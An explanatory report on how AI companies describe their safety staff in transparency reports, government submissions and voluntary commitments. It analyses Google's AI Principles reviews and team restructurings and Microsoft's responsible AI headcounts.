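# How AI companies describe their safety staffing in transparency reports and government submissions

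## The documents and the claims they make about staff

AI companies regularly tell governments, investors and the public about their safety staff. They state how many people work on safety, what decisions those people can make, how much money and computing power they get, and how many products they review. Almost all of this information comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders rarely see a staff list or a budget, so they have to judge a company's effort from its own description and whatever journalists and former employees later reveal.

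"Safety staff" is a broad term for people who work to reduce harm from a company's AI, but the companies mostly use narrower labels. Responsible AI usually means work on fairness, privacy, reliability and product misuse, and many of the people who do it have another main job. Alignment is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Trust and safety teams deal with users who abuse a product. A company can count one of these groups or all of them, which makes staffing figures hard to compare.

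### Six kinds of document

The statements appear in documents of very different legal weight. The table lists the documents roughly from lightest to heaviest. The consequences shown apply in the United States unless the row lists another place.

| Document | Who reads it | What follows if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary yearly report | Customers, journalists, policy staff | Mostly embarrassment; regulators can pursue claims that deceive consumers |
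| Answer to a government request | Officials, and the public if they publish it | Lost credibility with the people who may later write the rules |
| Letter to a legislator | The legislator's staff, often the press | Political trouble; a knowing lie to a committee inquiry can be a crime |
| Sworn testimony | A committee or court | A knowing lie is perjury, with up to five years in prison |
| Framework that the law requires | Regulators in California and the European Union | Fines |
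| Securities filing | Investors and the financial regulator | Lawsuits by investors and penalties from the regulator |

A transparency report is a company's yearly account of its own AI governance, in which the company chooses the topics, the units and the period. Microsoft promised in July 2023 to publish one every year. In *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, it said this promise went beyond what it had agreed with the White House. The latest is the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

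A company has less freedom when it answers a government request, at least if the government sets the questions. The UK government made such a request in 2023, before its summit at Bletchley Park. In April 2025 Microsoft filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the G7. The scheme uses a fixed questionnaire, so readers can compare two companies' answers and notice what one left out.

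Recipients of both letters and testimony can ask follow-up questions. The legal difference is that sworn testimony is subject to perjury law. Federal law on false statements covers committee investigations and reviews even without an oath, but it may not cover a reply to a single senator's letter. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest miscount is not an offense in either a letter or testimony.

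A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in 2023. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

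Documents with more legal weight don't necessarily give more detail. A company whose lawyers expect a lawsuit over each sentence has reason to say only that it devotes "significant resources" to safety, though it could freely publish a number where doing so carried little risk.

### Four kinds of claim

A headcount claim is a statement of how many people work on safety, such as "We have 250 people working on responsible AI" (an invented example). Payroll records, an internal organisation chart or a layoff notice that names the team could contradict it.

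A mandate claim concerns what a team is responsible for and what it may decide or stop, such as "Our safety board can block any launch." A launch that went ahead over the board's objection would undermine this claim. A record with no blocked launches is weak evidence either way, since the board may have had nothing worth blocking or may have learned not to try.

Companies' claims about who has authority over safety decisions vary a lot in precision. The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, collected many of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nvidia describes separate risk teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene in model development timelines" and in product launches. Cohere says its chief executive delegates to its chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe to release. Microsoft says the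 decision belongs to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Cohere's claim is the easiest to check because it identifies who has the final say in a disagreement. Nvidia's would be true even if its risk teams were overruled every time they intervened. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto.

Resource claims state how much money or computing power a company sets aside for safety work, for example, "We will spend a tenth of our research budget on safety." Internal budgets, logs of who used the company's computers, or many refused requests from the safety team could contradict this claim. The company also needs to specify which budget the percentage refers to and what period it covers. A tenth of this year's budget may be far less than a tenth of next year's, and without an end date, no one can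 say when the company has broken its promise.

A process claim describes what reviews take place and how many the company did, as in "We reviewed 300 products last year." The stronger version, "We review every product," would be false if a single product shipped without review. Microsoft's 2026 report lists more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses, its category for higher-stakes applications, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure comes to about ten for each working day, which could reflect a large and well-organised operation or a quick checklist. To tell which, a reader would need to know how many people did the reviewing and how many products they sent back.

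### Three questions about a headcount

A headcount means little until the company says whom it counts, how much of their time it counts, and what total readers should compare it with, even though it looks like the firmest of the four.

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli compare how "safety" is used in AI with its use in the older discipline of safety science. They argue that its meaning in AI has widened to include less severe harms and new kinds of harm. If they are right, a company can report a larger safety staff without hiring anyone, by adopting the wider meaning. The change in meaning also makes counts from different years hard to compare, even within one company.

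For the other two, suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and 400 of them do at least some safety work.

| Group | People | Share of time on safety | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and reviewers | 60 | All of it | 60 |
| Product engineers and lawyers | 220 | Half | 110 |
| Contact persons in other departments | 120 | A quarter | 30 |
| Total | 400 | | 200 |

A full-time equivalent is a unit that adds part-time work up into whole jobs. The company can truthfully write that 400 people work on safety, that it has 200 full-time equivalents on safety, or that it has a dedicated safety staff of 60. The largest figure is more than six times the smallest, and a reader who sees only one cannot work out the other two.

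The three figures are 4 per cent, 2 per cent and 0.6 per cent of the workforce. But the company might prefer to give the 60 dedicated people as a share of the employees who build AI models. If there are 1,500 of those employees, that share is 4 per cent, the same as the 400 people's share of the whole company.

This is most misleading when comparing staffing over time. Suppose the company lays off 30 of its 60 dedicated safety staff and asks 60 more engineers to spend half their time on safety. Its safety headcount rises from 400 to 430 and its full-time equivalents stay at 200, but its dedicated staff halves. A press release about growth and a newspaper story about cuts could both be accurate. Or suppose that nobody leaves, the safety headcount grows from 400 to 500, and the company doubles to 20,000 employees. Safety staff increase by a quarter, but their share of the workforce falls from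 4 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Two sets of voluntary promises prompted much of the reporting. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

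The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. Under the first, companies disclose their safety procedures and their red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Under the sixth, they publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. (The text calls these model reports "transparency reports", a narrower sense of the term than the yearly company report.) The seventh mentions staff, saying that the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It specifies no power that any team would gain, although the wording sounds like a mandate claim. None of the eight commitments requires a company to report staff numbers.

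The commitments about particular models applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models then on the market. The companies intended to keep all the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press story carried by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In practice the companies reported on themselves. For example, Salesforce's *Voluntary AI Commitments* announced a white paper on the company's "significant progress".

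The second set came from the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not bring the model's risks below the limits it had set.

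Two of the eight points in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of which is in the policy database AGORA, concern staffing. In point VI, the companies agree to meet their commitments partly by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". This covers both mandate and resources but doesn't define "sufficient". In point VII, they promise public transparency about all of this, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company could plausibly use that exception to withhold the size of its safety budget from the public, though it would still have to share fuller details with trusted parties such as its home government.

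Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve with published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues name six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

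A newer American promise is more specific about staff. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In December the companies agreed to deadlines, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by the end of that month. The list of deadlines does not specify the team's size. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

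### Safety-washing

Critics often call these documents safety-washing, meaning that they present a company as safer or more careful than its conduct supports. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", the same accusation about the environment. The essay *Safetywashing*, on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term to describe companies that overstate how much their work helps with alignment, although a commenter there remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018.

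Academic writers use similar terms. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics-washing as the use of ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) uses as its standard example a company that publishes an ethics pledge without a policy, board or audits to support it.

A company can give a misleading description of its safety staff without lying or acting in bad faith. The LessWrong essay gives the example of hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. The signs save the hotel money and probably help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up surely mean what they say. Similarly, a safety team may do useful research and also improve the company's image. The description is misleading when it doesn't match the company's conduct, so anyone who calls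 it misleading needs evidence about both.

Stelling and colleagues observe that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. They add that judging a company by its documents can also mislead in the other direction, since a company with strong internal practices but little documentation will look worse than it is.

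A reorganisation alone doesn't show that an earlier staffing figure was wrong or that safety work has declined. A company might report a safety team of 60 in May and dissolve it in November, with 50 people moving into product groups and ten leaving. The figure would still have been correct in May, though it would look much worse if managers had already decided on the change when they published it. The effect on safety depends on whether the 50 still spend their time on the same work and whether anyone kept the power to delay a launch. The company might argue that specialists catch more problems when they sit beside the engineers. Its critics might answer that the specialists now report to the person whose product they are supposed to delay. Both arguments are reasonable, and reorganisation announcements seldom give enough information to choose between them.

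## Google's AI Principles progress reports, 2019 to 2026

Google began publishing a yearly report on its AI governance in 2019, four years before Microsoft promised to do the same. The reports describe how it applies its AI Principles, which it adopted in June 2018 after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. The original Principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The reports are Google's main public account of who decided whether projects met these standards and what powers they had.

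### How a review worked

Google first described its reviewers in a post in December 2018, six months after it adopted the Principles. Kent Walker, its senior vice president of global affairs, wrote the post, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. Google had set up three groups. A responsible innovation team handled day-to-day reviews and made the first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases, including decisions that affected several products. The responsible innovation team had full-time and part-time members, including ethicists, lawyers and human rights specialists, but Walker did not say how many of each it had.

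Google reported more than 100 reviews of projects under its AI Principles. Most of the projects already fit them. Google changed some, such as research on visual speech recognition, where it spelled out the benefits for disabled users and the limits of the model. It held back a small number, including a general-purpose facial recognition service that customers could have built into their own software. Google also promised an advisory group of outside experts. It announced one in March 2019 and dissolved it within two weeks, after employees objected to one of the members.

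Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) explains the steps of a review:

1. Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. The central team also searched the list of coming projects and customer deals for risky ones.
2. Reviewers considered each of the Principles and looked for similar cases in a library of past decisions.
3. If necessary, they consulted experts on how to reduce the risk, and the product team changed its plans.
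4. The central team decided how to proceed. If a difficult case could affect several products, it went to the executive council, which could order large changes or stop the project.

A review could end in approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, or non-approval, according to Google's 2022 post *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that most projects were approved if they adopted the reviewers' suggestions. By then reviewers were using a formal risk framework, in which they multiplied the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered the harm of not launching. For example, a diagnostic tool might raise fairness or privacy concerns, but withholding it could leave some patients undiagnosed.

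It is less clear how far a product team had to obey. Synced's *A Look at Google's Efforts to Earn Public Trust Through ML Fairness* (2020) reports that Google told a press briefing in October 2020 that its fairness specialists shared their expertise and product teams then took ownership of "whether and how to implement" any AI Principles processes. According to the 2020 report, however, leaders signed off the agreed changes, which then became part of the product's development plan. The two accounts could both be right if the briefing concerned advice and the report concerned formal reviews. In that case, a product team's obligations would depend heavily on whether its project entered a formal review. At that time, a project got one if somebody asked for it or the central team spotted the risk. Three years later, in the *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), Google made the stronger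 claim that it reviewed all its generative AI projects.

### What the reviewers stopped

Google's decisions not to sell or release certain technologies are the best evidence that the reviewers had real power. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes a text-to-speech system that could learn a new voice from much less data than usual. Reviewers worried that someone could use it to imitate a real person. They judged the research paper safe to publish, but Google did not release the code. After several similar cases, the executive council made this a company-wide rule for text-to-speech models.

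A stronger example involves lending. In 2019 a review committee in Google Cloud, which sells computing services to businesses, considered products that would assess people's creditworthiness. It decided against them because they could disadvantage people by gender or race, and it confirmed the decision in mid-2020. A second committee, made up of four senior executives who all had to agree, handled custom projects for individual customers and turned down many of the proposed credit projects. Google Cloud then paused all custom AI work on creditworthiness, and the pause was still in force when Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) came out. Google lost business by refusing this work, and a bank that had bought such a system could have contradicted the company's account.

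Google's decisions on artificial faces became more permissive over time. In 2021, according to a Google post that year, reviewers decided not to release models that generate photorealistic faces because people could use them for deepfakes. In 2022 the company at first blocked its new image generators from producing any people, even in internal tests. Employees testing them complained, partly because other companies' models could do it. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces, found that an existing filter could identify the photorealistic ones, and allowed images of people without such faces. Google still did not release the Imagen generator to the public. By 2023 it had weighed the risk of deepfakes against the benefits for small businesses and creators, and had agreed to offer image generation with strict testing and filters. The reviewers may have relaxed because the filters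 improved or because competitors had already released similar products. Google's account is consistent with either explanation.

These cases show that the reviewers could say no, but not how often they did. Google selected the examples and described the overall results with words such as "most" and "a small number".

### The exits of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, a research group separate from the one that ran the reviews. In December 2020 Gebru said Google had fired her. By her account, managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions for staying. Google treated her reply as an offer to resign and said it had accepted. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff the paper had not met the company's standard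 for publication.

Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, after she publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. The company said she had broken its code of conduct by moving confidential files out of its systems. Press reports at the time said she had been searching her work messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes both exits as dismissals.

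The 2021 report covers this in one sentence. Google wrote that after "a prominent researcher left Google in the past year", it had made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, appointed human resources specialists to look at some sensitive exits, and more than doubled the team that works on keeping employees. The sentence names nobody and mentions only one of the two departures. It most likely refers to Gebru, since her dispute began with the review of a paper. The word "left" is consistent with both her account and Google's, but it would be an odd word for Mitchell, whom Google openly dismissed. The changes suggest that Google thought its procedures had failed in some way, but the report does not explain how.

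Google then described bringing "dozens of research and technical teams" into one organisation, Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology, led by Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. DeepLearning.AI's article describes her appointment as coming amid the uproar over the two exits. Google's own 2021 post presented the organisation as a way to bring together teams working on tools and research, and did not mention the exits. A single senior leader could have given the ethics researchers more influence or more supervision, and the report does not show which happened.

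Google kept using the two researchers' work and ideas. In the same year, the executive council discussed large language models, the subject of Gebru's paper. It decided that research could continue cautiously but that no such model should launch without a full review. Mitchell and Gebru had also proposed model cards in a 2019 paper with several colleagues. Google listed that paper among its achievements in the 2019 report and still included a case study on model cards in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025). A company's counts of papers and tools are therefore weak evidence of who still works there.

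### How many people did the work

Google gave several staffing figures in 2021 and 2022, each for a different group. The table lists them alongside the size Wired later reported for the central review team.

| Group | Size | When |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the start of AI Principles governance | Half a dozen | 2018 |
| Employees involved in AI Principles governance | Hundreds, across dozens of teams | 2021 |
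| Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology | "Growing to 200" experts | 2021 |
| Employees with full-time responsible AI roles | More than 200 | 2022 |
| Principles Pioneers, volunteers who advise on the Principles | 423 | 2022 |
| Responsible Innovation, the central review team | About 30 | January 2024 |

The first two rows come from one sentence in the 2021 report and may overstate the growth. The sentence starts with six or so full-time employees and ends with hundreds of people who have some part in the work, which could include a lawyer who advised on two reviews a year. Google had also redrawn its three tiers. In 2018 the first tier was the responsible innovation team. In 2021 it was the product teams, with their own privacy, user experience and trust and safety specialists, and the central team was second. The new arrangement may well have caught problems earlier, but it also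 meant that many more people counted as part of governance.

The most useful figure is the more than 200 employees in the 2022 blog post, because Google specified that they were full-time. The closest figure to a staff total in the yearly reports seems to be the 2021 report's "growing to 200", which refers to the expected size of one research organisation. The 2022 figure covers people across the company who put responsible practices into operation, and Google didn't explain how the two groups overlapped.

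The volunteers, called Pioneers, were the fastest-growing group, increasing from 75 people at the end of 2021 to 423 across 98 offices in 2022. They took part under a Google policy that let employees spend a fifth of their working hours on a side project with their manager's approval. If all of them used the full allowance, their time equaled that of about 85 full-time employees. The true figure was probably lower, since not every volunteer finds a free day each week.

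### The split of the central review team

Jen Gennai founded and directed the Responsible Innovation team, which began in 2018. Its job was to work with product teams and check that Google's products met the company's commitments on fairness, privacy and safety, according to a company profile, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In the 2022 report, Google announced that it had expanded the team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity, calling this "a milestone moment" that reflected the maturity of its governance. Croak and Gennai (2023) presented the report that January in a post, *Responsible AI*, and wrote that applying principles to a new technology would be impossible without a strong governance structure.

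The structure changed again about a year later. In January 2024 Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, citing four people familiar with the changes, that Gennai had left the role and that Google was dividing her team. Nine in ten of the team's roughly 30 members were moving to the trust and safety department, and the rest were staying where they were. There seemed to be no layoffs. BTW Media's summary of the article, *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, says that Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left in the same month.

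The team had carried out more than 500 reviews in the previous year, including one of the chatbot Bard. That is about 17 reviews for each of its 30 members, or one every three weeks. This seems manageable if most reviews were short, though some were not. Google put its language model LaMDA through eleven separate reviews.

A Google spokesperson told Wired that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain* quotes a company statement that the change brought "responsible innovation work to the center of trust and safety efforts". Some employees had not heard how the reviews would be done after the change.

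Google had hinted at the change in its report for 2023. The company wrote that it was "working to integrate and expand" many of its AI Principles operations "across different functions", and that it was building the reviews into its general system for managing business risk. The chapter on internal governance refers to "AI governance teams" and does not name Responsible Innovation. Readers who did not know that Google was about to divide the team would probably have read this as a description of growth, especially as the same chapter reported that the number of reviews had more than doubled.

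In April 2024 the company also moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, which builds its main models. Google's *Building for our AI future* confirmed that other responsibility teams had already gone to trust and safety. Google argued that the researchers would be closer to where it builds models and that the changes made accountability clearer. This is a reasonable argument, because a problem found during training is usually easier to fix than one found just before launch. But a separate group, whose whole job was to test projects against the Principles, became a small part of a large department with many other duties. If Google kept nearly all of these people, as seems likely, its safety headcount barely changed, but the reviewers now reported to different managers, and the company did not explain what they could still block.

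### What the later reports count

Google published its next two yearly reports in February 2025 and February 2026. Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, signed both forewords. Richardson and King (2026) announced the second report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. It was still the current report in late November 2026, when Google's policy page *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* linked to it. Neither report gives a staff total or a number of AI Principles reviews, and neither mentions the Responsible Innovation team.

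The next table shows how the counts changed.

| Report | Reviews | Research and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | "Hundreds" of projects in a year | 79 papers in a year |
| 2020 | "Hundreds" since the last report | More than 200 papers since the last report |
| 2021 | No total | More than 500 papers since 2018 |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" in a year | More than 200 papers in a public collection (from the 2022 blog post) |
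| 2023 | More than 500 in a year | More than 200 papers since 2012 |
| February 2025 | No total | More than 300 papers; more than 150 red-team exercises |
| February 2026 | No total | More than 350 red-team exercises in a year |

Google's review counts have always been hard to compare. If the number more than doubled to just over 500 in 2023, there were about 250 reviews in 2022. But Google's 2022 post referred to "thousands" of reviews since 2019. That means at least 2,000 in under four years, or an average of more than 500 a year, about twice the 2022 number. The larger figure may include informal consultations, or reviews by committees in Google Cloud and other divisions. Google didn't define a review in either place, so both claims could be accurate. Google no longer publishes a yearly number of reviews, though Microsoft still does.

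The paper counts have a similar problem. The total went from more than 500 since 2018 to more than 200 since 2012, even though the second period is longer. Most likely, the first figure included everything related to responsible innovation and the second only the papers in an online database. The figure of more than 300 in the 2025 report also seems to cover many years. In mid-2024, Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) had already given "more than 300 papers" as the company's output since 2012. The 2025 report gives no period for the figure, which makes it easy to misread. A news article reposted by the site JikGuard, *Google releases responsible AI report while removing its anti-weapons pledge*, treated the 300 papers as the work of 2024 alone, which would have been a huge increase in research.

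The red-team figures may also mislead anyone who compares them. Google wrote in the 2025 report that its Content Adversarial Red Team "has conducted over 150" exercises, but gave no starting date. In its *Progress Report* (2026), the company counted more than 350 in 2025 alone. The work has clearly grown, but the figures don't show by how much, nor do they show how long an exercise took, how many people ran it or how often it changed a product.

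Other items in the 2025 report are less related to staffing. Google had committed $120 million to AI education worldwide, and 19,000 security professionals had filled in its questionnaire on AI risks. It had also certified several products under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a third party had rated Google Cloud's AI governance as "mature". A company could achieve all of this with a safety team of any size.

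There is a good argument that the newer approach is better, because tests of a finished model measure safety more directly than the number of committee meetings does. The 2025 report follows a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, so readers can compare it with reports from other companies that use the same framework. Google also published a separate report assessing Gemini 3 against the dangerous capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. An outside expert can examine such a report and dispute its findings, which was not possible with a bare count of reviews.

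The newer reports don't describe any failed projects like the credit products or the facial recognition service. The product case studies in the 2025 report are about systems that Google released, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, and the research assistant NotebookLM. The 2026 report covers Gemini 3, a browsing agent and flood forecasts, among other things. Perhaps testing now solves problems early enough that Google rarely needs to cancel anything, or perhaps the company still cancels projects and prefers not to write about them.

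The 2026 report names some new groups. A Novel AI Testing team evaluates new kinds of systems, such as advanced agents. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", which is a clear claim about its mandate, since a body that approves releases can presumably refuse them. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, gives recommendations on the long-term effects of AI that matches human abilities. Google doesn't say how large any of these groups are, who sits on the Launch Review forum, or whether the forum has ever refused a model.

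### The revised AI Principles

With the 2025 report, Google also replaced the Principles. The new version has three parts: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It omits the list of applications that Google would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, which the 2023 report had still included in full.

Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the change, gave several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that gave companies more common rules to draw on. The post also cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development and work with companies to support national security. Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international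 law and human rights" and to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

The revision affects the staff who review projects, because the old list gave them fixed grounds for refusing one. Reviewers still had to interpret the list, and in 2022 the Responsible Innovation team was testing a framework to help them decide what counted as unacceptable surveillance, with questions about who would use a system and for what purpose. But once they decided that a project fell within the list, no commercial benefit was supposed to justify approving it. Under the new Principles, a reviewer who objects to a weapon or a surveillance system has to show that it conflicts with international law or human rights, or persuade colleagues that its benefits do not justify its risks.

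## Microsoft's counts of responsible AI staff

Microsoft has given clearer headcounts than Google. In 2023 it published a company-wide count of people working on responsible AI, and in 2024 it published a larger one. Both times it indicated how many of them did this work full time. Microsoft published the first count two months after it closed a team that worked on responsible AI.

### The Ethics and Society team

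Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, which another group, the Office of Responsible AI, had written. A former employee recalled that people would read the principles and not know how they applied. The team showed people how to apply them, and made rules where none existed. It also created a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product could cause harm.

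The team was largest in 2020, with about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and most of the others moved to other jobs at Microsoft. On 6 March 2023 the company told the remaining members that it was eliminating the team, as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

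Platformer obtained audio of a meeting held after the October reorganisation, in which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the team that much of it would move to other parts of the company. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly was "very very high". He declined an employee's request to reconsider. He also told staff that the team was "evolving" and would not go away, and that individual product teams would take on more of the work, but the team lasted another five months.

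The audio is unusually good evidence because an executive was explaining a decision to the people it affected rather than to the press. The executive tied the October cut directly to the speed of release. The link to the March layoff is weaker, since Microsoft was cutting jobs across the company at the time. Members of the team did see a connection, saying that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI tools before their rivals. Microsoft also had a lot of money at stake, having told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

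The team could warn about a product but apparently could not block its release. In 2022 its researchers tested Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI system to make pictures from written descriptions. When they entered just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, they could hardly tell the results from the artist's own work. They suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace where people who searched for an artist's name could buy that artist's work. Employees said that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft chose other remedies, in which case the team influenced the product but somebody else decided how much protection was enough.

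In its reply about the layoff, Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. It said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, took this to mean that the product teams now had plenty of such people. But Microsoft gave no figure, and the number could have risen over the six years even if it fell in the last one.

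Microsoft had a reasonable case for putting the specialists inside product teams if those teams could not work out how the principles applied to them. One employee objected that this left nobody to look at the design of AI products as a whole.

### From nearly 350 people to over 400

In May 2023, Microsoft said its responsible AI staff had grown to nearly 350 people, 129 of them full time. A year later, its first transparency report gave a total of over 400, more than half of them full time. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from these.

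| | May 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Nearly 350 | Over 400 |
| Full time | 129 | More than 200 |
| Part time | About 220 | About 200 or fewer |
| Full-time share | 37 per cent | More than 50 per cent |

The total rose by about 50 people, or a seventh, while the number working full time rose by at least 70, or more than half. The part-time group must therefore have shrunk, probably because some of its members switched to responsible AI full time. The total understated the growth in full-time staff, whereas the usual worry is that a company will add part-timers to make its safety staff look bigger.

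The growth in Microsoft's count included existing employees as well as new hires. Someone who already knows a product may be more useful than a newcomer, but the count can also rise without any change in the work if a manager just adds "responsible AI" to an engineer's job description. Without separate figures for new hires, transfers and people with new duties, readers can't tell how much of the growth reflected extra work on safety.

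Readers also could not have learned from the totals that Microsoft had closed its Ethics and Society team, which had once had 30 members and had seven at the end. The total published two months later could be accurate and still not show the closure. Seven people are 2 per cent of 350, too few to notice in a rounded figure, and the colleagues who had moved in October 2022 may still have counted if their new jobs included some responsible AI work.

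### The share of AI employees

The research company glass.ai estimated that Microsoft had 7,133 AI employees in March 2023. On that estimate, the 350 people with some responsible AI duties were equal to 4.9 per cent of the AI workforce, and the 129 full-time specialists were equal to 1.8 per cent.

These shares are rough, partly because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of people. Microsoft's responsible AI community includes people in policy and research as well as engineering, and an outside estimate of AI employees might leave many of them out. If 100 of the 350 were not among the 7,133, then 3.5 per cent of AI employees would have had responsible AI duties.

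The comparison is harder for 2024 because the workforce estimate was by then more than a year old. If the AI workforce had grown to about 8,150, the 400 people with responsible AI duties would have made up 4.9 per cent of it, the same share as before. The full-time share would have stayed at 1.8 per cent only if the workforce had passed 11,000. If the workforce was between those two sizes, the share of people with some responsible AI duties fell while the share of full-time specialists rose.

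### What the 400 people worked on

The sharpest criticism of the 2024 figure came within days of the report, in *Who’s Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. Its main arguments were that the number was small next to Microsoft's AI workforce, that much of the work had little to do with safety, and that the report ignored extreme risks.

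In its first argument, the Center assumed that the 400 people amounted to 300 full-time equivalents, and concluded that "at most" 4 per cent of the AI workforce worked on responsibility. The 300 is a guess. It would be right if just over half the people worked full time and the others gave half their time, but Microsoft never said how much time the others gave. At a tenth of their time, the total would be about 220, and at three quarters, about 350. The Center was right that Microsoft had probably hired more AI employees since March 2023, which would lower the percentage, but the 300 could be too low, so "at most" is too strong.

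The guess makes little difference to the conclusion. Even if all 400 had worked full time on responsible AI, they would have equalled only 5.6 per cent of the older workforce estimate. The Center was also right to point out that almost half of them had other duties, which is easy to miss in a headline about 400 people. But it did not offer a standard for how large the share should be. A company might need many more than 400 specialists, or it might do better with 50 who have the authority to stop a launch than with 400 who can only advise.

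The second argument uses examples of the team's work. The Center quoted a line about "accelerating scientific discovery in natural sciences" as something the responsible AI team had been doing, and commented that helping biologists and chemists is not the same as making Microsoft's own AI safe. That is true, but the line may not describe the team's work. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) uses the same words for one of three goals of Accelerating Foundation Models Research, a programme that gives academics access to AI models on Microsoft's computers. Another goal is to align AI with human values. If Microsoft used the line in the same way in 2024, the Center mistook a goal of an outside research programme for a duty of the 400 people.

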